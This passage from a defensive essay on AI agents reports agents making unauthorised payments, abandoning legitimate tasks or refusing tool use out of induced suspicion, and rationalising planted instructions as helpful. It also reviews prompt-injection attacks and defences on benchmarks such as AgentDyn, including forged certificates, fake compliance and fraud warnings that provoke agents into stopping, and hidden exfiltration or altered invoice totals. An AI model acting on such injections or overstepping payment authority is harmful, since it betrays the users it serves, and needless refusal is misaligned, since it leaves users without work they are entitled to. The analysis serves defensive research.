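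This is a useful test, and few others resemble it. By the calculation above, zero failures in 151 tasks is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2%. The test also counts two different errors together, since an agent that exceeds its permission may have ranked its sources wrongly. The agent could look at the evidence behind each hint. The forged certificate is harder because the evidence itself is false, and the assistant has to realise it needs a record from another source.

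The report also tests for bad decisions without any injection. OpenAI placed agents in realistic workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Without rules about when to ask for confirmation, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests and Astra in 6.8%. With the rules, the rates fell to 7.4% and 4.3%. Since nobody was deceiving the agents, these are mistakes and not judgement failures in the sense used here. But an agent that still sometimes spends money without permission when nobody is trying to trick it has little safety margin against an attacker.

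Those 4.3% of tests aren't comparable with a 0.21% injection rate, because OpenAI chose the workplace tests to be difficult. The contrast does suggest that judgement is tested less thoroughly than resistance to injection. Developers report injection results by attempt, by tool and by safeguard, while the judgement tests are few and mostly new. These scores don't measure how often a current agent would pay the supplier with the forged certificate.

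### Can the problem be fully solved?

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering on the web, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. The NCSC's comparison with SQL injection, described earlier, supports this view.

By July 2026 some observers were more hopeful. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, refers to the zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that the attack success rate "drops to ~0" when Claude Code combines a well-aligned model with injection detectors and its auto mode.

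These positions conflict less than they seem to, because "solved" can mean two things. OpenAI and the NCSC use it to mean that no attack will work, whoever designs it. Cherny is describing how often known attacks work in a particular product. A near-zero success rate in a fixed set of tests doesn't rule out an attack that nobody has found yet, and the history of the 12 defences gives good reason to expect one, so OpenAI's view still stands under the first meaning.

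The second meaning matters more to most companies, and there the pessimists have a weaker case because nobody has shown that the rate can't fall far enough for ordinary use. The acceptable rate depends on how many injections the agent receives and what it can do. At 0.2% per attempt, an assistant that receives a thousand injected emails a year would follow about two of them. That might be acceptable if it can only draft replies, but hardly if it can empty the payment account. Anthropic's rate for Opus 4.5 was about 1%, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem.

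SecurityWeek describes the realistic aim of security as making attacks harder and more expensive. If a working injection takes an expert several weeks to develop, most thieves will try something else. This difficulty deters attackers less when an agent is widely used, because one injection can work against every customer until the developer fixes the vulnerability.

How resistant agents are also depends on what counts as prompt injection. If the term includes false claims, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian propose, then fully solving it would require an agent that nobody can deceive, a standard people have never met either. An assistant evaluating a supplier, for example, could resist every planted command and still depend on whatever honest evidence it could find about that supplier.

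## How the defences strengthen and weaken each other

Training an agent to ignore planted commands can achieve little, because the attacker can plant false claims instead. Some defences against planted commands also make the agent worse at judging claims or finishing its work.

### Two routes to one payment

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a dishonest supplier has two ways to get a deposit out of the office assistant. It can plant an order to pay, or it can send a forged safety certificate. Each works 20% of the time. A supplier that tries both succeeds at least once with probability

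1 − (1 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.20) = 36%

The company then trains the assistant until planted instructions work only 1% of the time, and later adds an external limit that blocks nine in ten of the attacks that would still succeed.

| Defences | Supplier tries both routes | Supplier uses only the better route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 20% |
| Planted orders cut to 1% | 20.8% | 20% |
| The same, plus the outside limit | about 2.1% | 2% |

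The training nearly closes one route, yet it gives no protection against a supplier that would have sent the certificate anyway.

These figures assume that the routes succeed or fail independently, that hardening one doesn't affect the other, and that the outside limit works equally well on both. The last assumption is the most generous. If the limit stops 90% of planted orders but no forged certificates, the total stays at about 20.1%. Limits on payees and amounts work much like this, since a payment to the wrong supplier can satisfy both limits.

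It is also doubtful that the defences are independent. *AttackEval* (2026) reports that attacks combining disguised text with emotional manipulation succeeded 97.6% of the time against a defence it describes as strong against either technique alone.

Attackers also don't always find the more effective technique. *AutoPI* (2026) gave an adaptive attacker 150 attempts per scenario against Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the attacker failed in 60% of scenarios. When it was restricted to a single technique that fakes the structure of the conversation, it failed in only 36%. A developer who relies on tests with an unrestricted attacker may therefore overestimate how well an agent resists someone who already knows its weak point.

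The remaining assumption, that defences leave each other alone, fails in several ways.

| Interaction | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Source labels help an agent discount claims | Measured, but only together with an instruction to verify |
| Checks on actions catch injections that the model has obeyed | Measured |
| Ignoring all outside instructions breaks legitimate tasks | Measured |
| Suspicion makes agents abandon tasks, and attackers can provoke it | Measured |
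| Checks repeat errors in the labels they rely on | Measured in teams of agents, otherwise argued |
| Strict obedience suppresses justified objections | Argued |
| Discretion gives persuasion more to work on | Partly measured |
| Isolation hides context that judgement needs | Lost utility measured, worse judgement seen in single cases |
| Confirmation passes a deception on to a person | Argued, with one recorded example |

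### Labels and action checks

A correct source label shows how much independent evidence the assistant has, although it can't show whether a certificate is genuine. If the assistant knows that three documents share a source, it can avoid treating them as independent. In the earlier calculation, that error produced 99.9% confidence instead of 63%.

In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) tested trust labels on a different kind of false claim, a fake compliance notice planted in documents that agents had to read. The right response was to carry on with the task. Under a system prompt that stressed caution, three models finished between 13% and 33% of 15 document tasks. Xiao then attached a trust level to the records and told the agents to check any low-trust warning against official records, or against the content itself, before stopping. With these changes, GPT-5.4 finished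 73% of the tasks, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash finished all of them.

The labels may have contributed little to this. When Xiao forged the label to make the notice appear to come from an authoritative system, the three models stopped in 0%, 20% and 7% of tasks, compared with 0%, 27% and 0% under the true label. The models were apparently consulting the official approval record, which the forgery hadn't changed. When Xiao changed that record as well, they stopped in at least 93% of tasks, which was then the right response. Labels seem most useful for marking which claims an agent should check, and the agent needs to check them against a record that the attacker can't edit. Xiao also supplied the labels by hand, whereas a real harness would have to work them out.

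Checks on actions help in the opposite direction. They are meant to judge whether a step serves the user, but they also catch a model that has already obeyed the wrong source. In a case from *HARDE* (2026), a user asked an agent to upload some files to GitHub, and one file contained an instruction to invite an outsider to the project. When the agent proposed the invitation, a monitor traced it to the file, blocked it and sent the agent back to the upload, which it finished. A fixed list of forbidden actions would probably have allowed the invitation, because inviting a collaborator is an ordinary action.

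*ActGov* (2026) checks each proposed action against a policy. It kept attack success at or below 0.7% for four models on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks. When there was no attack, Qwen3.6-Flash completed 66.7% of tasks with or without the check, but under attack the check lowered its completion rate from 65.0% to 58.6%.

A checker can still miss an attack if its test is too narrow. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) gives the example of an agent that should send a report to the user's supervisor. If an injection makes the agent send a copy to the attacker too, a checker that tests only whether the supervisor received the report will not detect the attack. In another example, the injection changes an invoice total from $500 to $50 in a summary. The agent performs no unusual action, so a check on its tools would not block the attack.

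### Ignoring every outside instruction

The simplest rule for resisting planted commands is to ignore all instructions in tool output. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built to show how this rule prevents agents from completing some legitimate tasks. For example, a user might ask an agent to buy something, and the checkout page might include an instruction to verify the account with a code that the shop has just emailed. The user never mentioned a code, but the agent can't complete the purchase without following that instruction.

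Each of the 60 user tasks contains at least one helpful instruction of this kind and forces the agent to change its plan. The tasks cover shopping, GitHub and daily errands, and average about seven steps. The researchers count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as needing any replanning, so a defence can do well on that benchmark by holding the agent to its first plan. The attacks appear where an outsider could plausibly write, such as a web page's advertising banner.

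The table gives percentages for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, except in the last row, because Meta SecAlign is a model of its own.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 63.3 | 56.1 | 31.2 |
| Spotlighting | 55.0 | 52.2 | 27.6 |
| ProtectAI filter | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| PIGuard filter | 10.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
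| PromptGuard 2 filter | 60.0 | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| Tool Filter (model picks its tools at the start) | 8.3 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Progent | 6.7 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| DRIFT (initial plan, with checks on changes to it) | 30.0 | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| CaMeL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 55.0 | 53.4 | 9.0 |

The defences with the lowest attack success mostly achieved it by preventing agents from completing their tasks. ProtectAI and PIGuard couldn't distinguish a request for a login code from an attack. Tool Filter removed tools that looked unnecessary at first but turned out to be essential. Progent's permission errors accumulated over long tasks until it had blocked almost every useful tool.

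The tradeoff looks even worse for newer models. Without any defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 70.7% of tasks under the standard attack, which succeeded 0.9% of the time. Attacks adapted to the scenarios succeeded 3.0% of the time. With the ProtectAI filter, the same model completed no tasks, even when it was not under attack. Li and colleagues suspect that newer models have trained on familiar attack templates. If so, a filter could be more valuable against better attacks, but only if the agent could still complete its tasks.

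CaMeL's zeros show that these programs failed, but they don't show that every fixed program must. A program written in advance can include a step for a login code if the model writing it predicts that one will be needed. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each group of tasks. *ActGov* also reports a large loss of utility for CaMeL on AgentDyn, so the problem isn't confined to one set of tests.

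One remedy is the explicit delegation described earlier, in which the harness marks a document, such as the purchasing guide, as one that the assistant may follow. Another is to have the assistant accept outside instructions that serve the task, but this makes it more vulnerable to near-target attacks, which Gong and colleagues designed to look as if they serve the task.

### When suspicion stops the work

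Developers can also accidentally train a model to be too suspicious. He et al. point out that an agent can refuse a jailbreak because the request itself is harmful, but when it encounters an indirect injection, it has to ignore one passage and keep using the text around it. If training gives a single score to the whole run, the agent may learn to quit whenever something looks suspicious, which stops the attack but also leaves the user's task unfinished.

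In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) looked for such side effects in small models from 2023 and 2024. They recorded whether each agent's first action, taken before it had read any tool output, was valid, and whether the run ended within ten steps or timed out.

| Model | Valid first action | Runs that ended in time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 8B with StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
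| Llama 3 8B with SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B with StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral 7B with SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

Only SecAlign's failures look like suspicion, since those models explicitly refused to use their tools in 46% to 47% of first steps. StruQ's models mostly produced malformed tool calls, perhaps because training on ordinary questions and answers weakened their ability to produce the required format. Li and Zhao conclude that defence training makes agents fundamentally unreliable, but their results for Meta SecAlign, which barely differs from an undefended model, suggest that the damage depends on how the model is trained.

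An attacker can also provoke suspicion on purpose. Xiao's main experiment used 51 tasks in about 21 simulated environments. It measured how often an agent failed a task when the fake compliance notice was present, among tasks the agent had completed without the notice.

| Model | Original prompt | Prompt stressing caution |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
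| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

The cautious prompt told agents to stop and report at any sign of risk. Gemini completed 96% of clean tasks with either prompt, so a developer who tested it only on clean tasks would have thought the extra caution did no harm. GPT-5.4's completion rate on clean tasks fell from 88% to 71% with the cautious prompt, so the notice did not cause all of its failures. Most conditions ran once per task, and GPT-5.4 was also the judge.

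The agents often stopped even though the fake notice was labelled as unverified and low in trust. A real attacker would be unlikely to include that label. A rival of the honest suppliers could write to the office assistant that the suppliers' accounts were under investigation for fraud, and win the order because the assistant abandoned the payment.

*INFUSE* (2026) distinguishes agents that refuse because they recognise an injection from agents that stop because they believe a fake business rule. A benchmark that checks only for harmful actions would score both as safe, even though the attacker may have wanted the agent to stop in the second case.

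Alarming wording may influence whether an agent stops more than the actual risk does. In seven document tasks, Xiao described the same legal hold once in emphatic warnings and once as plain facts about a court case. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stopped every time it read the warnings and never when it read the plain facts. The difference disappeared for that model in publishing tasks, so the result justifies testing for the problem but doesn't establish a general rule.

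Telling agents to verify a warning before stopping undoes much of the damage caused by false warnings, but it can also make them less cautious when the danger is real. In seven publishing tasks that contained confidential data, the verification prompt reduced Gemini's leaks from four to one but increased GPT-5.4's from two to three. These samples are tiny, but they show why developers have to test false and genuine warnings together. Training can also pair harmless cases with genuine ones, as Guo and colleagues did with harmless requests that look forbidden. An interface can also keep a warning from reaching the agent, as in 12 of Xiao's original 63 tasks, where the software discarded the free text that would have carried it.

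### Checks that share a mistake

Combining defences multiplies their protection only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the model and a separate checker each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If half of each one's misses come from the same mislabelled messages, about 5.3% get past both.

A check that infers the user's consent from role labels is likely to have this problem. If the harness labels a supplier's text as the manager's when passing it to the model, a checker that reads the same label will add "forward the bids" to the manager's list of tasks. The checker will then judge that forwarding the bids contributes strongly to those tasks. This failure is inferred rather than measured, but the boundary laundering between CaMeL agents described earlier is a related failure that has been measured.

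The remedy is to record consent outside the text the model reads. The harness can save the manager's original request when the manager submits it, and the checker can refer to that copy.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) does something similar for messages between agents. It combines cryptographic signatures on the messages with a filter on tool output, restricted privileges and a detector for unusual behaviour. Together, these defences reduced successful injections from 31.2% to 4.2% and added 4.7% to the running time of a six-agent workflow. A signature proves which agent sent a message but not where the agent got the content, so a legitimate agent can still sign a planted instruction that it copied from a web page.

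Layers can also break each other through ordinary software faults. In *The Price of Safety* (2026), researchers wrapped four defences around an agent's memory. One layer cut another off from the stored data, and the second layer failed on every question until they repaired it. They noticed the fault because the software crashed, but a silent failure could have produced figures that looked valid.

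### Obedience and discretion

Suppose the manager says "pay the first supplier today", and a colleague with no authority over the payment emails "don't pay them, their bank details changed last night". Under the strict ranking that Guo and colleagues use for training, the assistant should ignore the colleague's instruction because it conflicts with the manager's. But the email also contains a fact the manager would want to know. A model that has learned to disregard all conflicting text could ignore that fact along with the instruction.

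No experiment described here measures how often hierarchy training suppresses a justified objection. The grading programs in *IH-Challenge* check only whether a reply satisfies the higher-ranked message, so its good scores don't show whether a model objects when it should.

There is more evidence about the danger of giving agents discretion. An agent that can depart from its orders for a good reason may also do so for a bad one that an attacker has made look good. When Xiao's cautious prompt gave agents wide discretion to stop, false warnings worked far more often. In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B, a 2024 model, rationalised an injection as helpful to the user's request in 10.9% of cases. This is suggestive but doesn't settle the matter, because there is no comparison of the same model with more and with less discretion facing the same persuasion.

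The two worries require different permissions, so an agent can have wide freedom to question an instruction but very little to add actions of its own. The office assistant could then pause the payment and tell the manager about the changed bank details, but it couldn't switch to the new account, even if an email explained why it should. A false objection can still waste the manager's time. To limit this, the assistant should check the company's own records for confirmation before it pauses anything, and include what it found in its message.

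This arrangement keeps most of the benefit of a strict hierarchy because nobody outside the hierarchy gains the power to direct the agent. It works less well when delay is harmful, such as when a late payment would lead to a power cut.

### Missing context and misled approvers

Isolation protects a model by hiding text from it, but a good decision may depend on that text. In the AgentDyn results, this problem appears as unfinished tasks. The effect on decision quality is harder to find in the figures. The clearest case is the FIDES agent described earlier, which changed a user's password in response to a transaction whose description it wasn't allowed to read.

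A partial remedy is to pass structured evidence through the barrier instead of just a conclusion. The reading model could report a certificate's number, its issuer and the email it came from, and ordinary code could look the number up. The planning model would get checkable evidence without seeing any sentence the supplier wrote. However, someone has to decide in advance which fields matter, so the planning model won't see an unexpected detail in the body of the email.

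Asking a person restores some of that context, but only if the person receives it. An assistant that asks "Pay the certified supplier?" is already presenting the supplier's claim of certification as its own. In one of Xiao's transcripts, an agent similarly repeated the fake compliance notice to the user and recommended confirming clearance before anyone used the file. It also mentioned that the file's own record said "approved", but explained that it had "treated the visible banner as authoritative". A careful user could have spotted the problem, but a busy one would have gone looking for a hold that didn't exist.

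Li and colleagues found that agents often stopped to ask for confirmation when something unexpected came up, so they added an instruction to finish every task without asking. Their figures therefore describe agents without this safeguard, and no one in the experiment acted as the approver. There is still little evidence on whether people catch what the agent missed. They should have a better chance if software writes the confirmation request from its own records, as suggested earlier.

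### Fixed plans or trained judgement

A company can respond with either a narrow agent that follows a plan fixed in advance or a broad agent that relies on its training to decide what to do in each situation.

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that training can't make an agent's actions safe, and that software outside the model has to enforce safety at the moment the agent acts. Its reasoning is that harmful content is visible in a model's output, but a harmful action is one that exceeds the authority someone granted, which the output doesn't show. This understates what training can do. With PIPETTE, He and colleagues trained agents to check before each action whether it served what the user had asked for, and attacks then succeeded much less often. But the paper is right that training can't guarantee safety. A trained model may misjudge what the user authorised, while a program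 that caps payments at £1,000 will enforce the cap whatever the model decides.

There is also less reason to expect training to solve prompt injection as models improve. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) observes that stronger models also write more complex attacks, and suggests using several layers of defence.

The argument for the broad agent is that it can complete its tasks. On AgentDyn, Meta SecAlign completed more than half of the tasks under attack, and CaMeL completed none. However, 9.0% of the attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign, which would be unacceptable for an agent with an open payment account. Meta SecAlign's higher completion rate may also partly reflect other differences between the systems. The Llama model it came from completed only 10% of the same tasks without an attack, and resistance training alone is unlikely to explain so large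 an improvement.

The design that suits a task depends mainly on how much the user can specify beforehand. *AutoDojo* classified 18 of AgentDyn's 60 requests as fully specified, 30 as leaving some details open, and 12 as leaving the choice of action open. A fixed plan should suit the fully specified requests best, although even a fully specified purchase can unexpectedly require a login code.

It also helps if a program can check whether the work is finished. *LoopTrap* (2026) tested attacks that keep an agent from stopping. The attacks made agents take 2.33 times as many steps on average, but were less effective on tasks with an objective test of completion than on open-ended ones.

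A narrow agent therefore suits monthly invoices, refunds under a published policy and transfers between known systems, because the steps repeat, the values are easy to check, and mistakes can cost money. A broad agent suits research, programming in a disposable copy of a project and sorting an inbox, as long as someone can undo what it does. GPT-4o's completion rate under attack on AgentDyn fell from 100% on two-step tasks to 23.6% on tasks with more than ten steps, so splitting a long job into short ones may help either design.

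The supplier task fits neither description. Comparing unfamiliar offers needs judgement, and the payment at the end needs a fixed rule.

### A combined design for the office assistant

The company can divide the job at that point. The following design combines defences from the previous sections, and nobody has tested the combination.

1. The harness stores the manager's request separately and attaches the sending account to every email. Summaries and saved notes keep that source.
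2. A model with hierarchy training reads the offers. It may follow the purchasing guide, because the manager named it, but it has no access to payments or outgoing email.
3. For each offer, the model fills in a form with the price, delivery date, deposit and certificate number, along with the email that each came from.
4. Ordinary code looks up the certificate in the certifier's register, using an address from the company's records and not from the supplier's email.
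5. The model recommends an offer and explains its choice. It may object or ask a question at any time. If an email contains a warning, the model checks it against the company's records before it stops.
6. Separate software prepares one deposit, to an account on the approved list and below the £1,000 cap.
7. The harness writes the approval request. It lists which claims the company has verified and which rest only on the supplier's word.

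Both of the supplier's original attacks now fail even if the model fully believes or obeys them. The order to forward the competing bids reaches a model that can't send email, and the forged certificate fails when it is checked against the register. A rival's false fraud warning leads to a search of the company's records, and if the search finds nothing, the comparison continues.

The company would still have to test each layer's contribution by switching off one at a time and attacking the system with the others running. It should also count the legitimate orders that the assistant completes, because a broken register lookup that rejected every supplier would also block every forged certificate.

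The dishonest supplier's one remaining good attack is to lie about the delivery date. It obtains a genuine certificate, offers a fair price and promises delivery in a week, knowing it needs three months. The register confirms the certificate, the account is on the approved list, and the deposit is under the cap. No independent record of the delivery date exists, so the approval request marks the date as the supplier's claim. The manager needs the goods next week and has no better offer, so she approves the payment.
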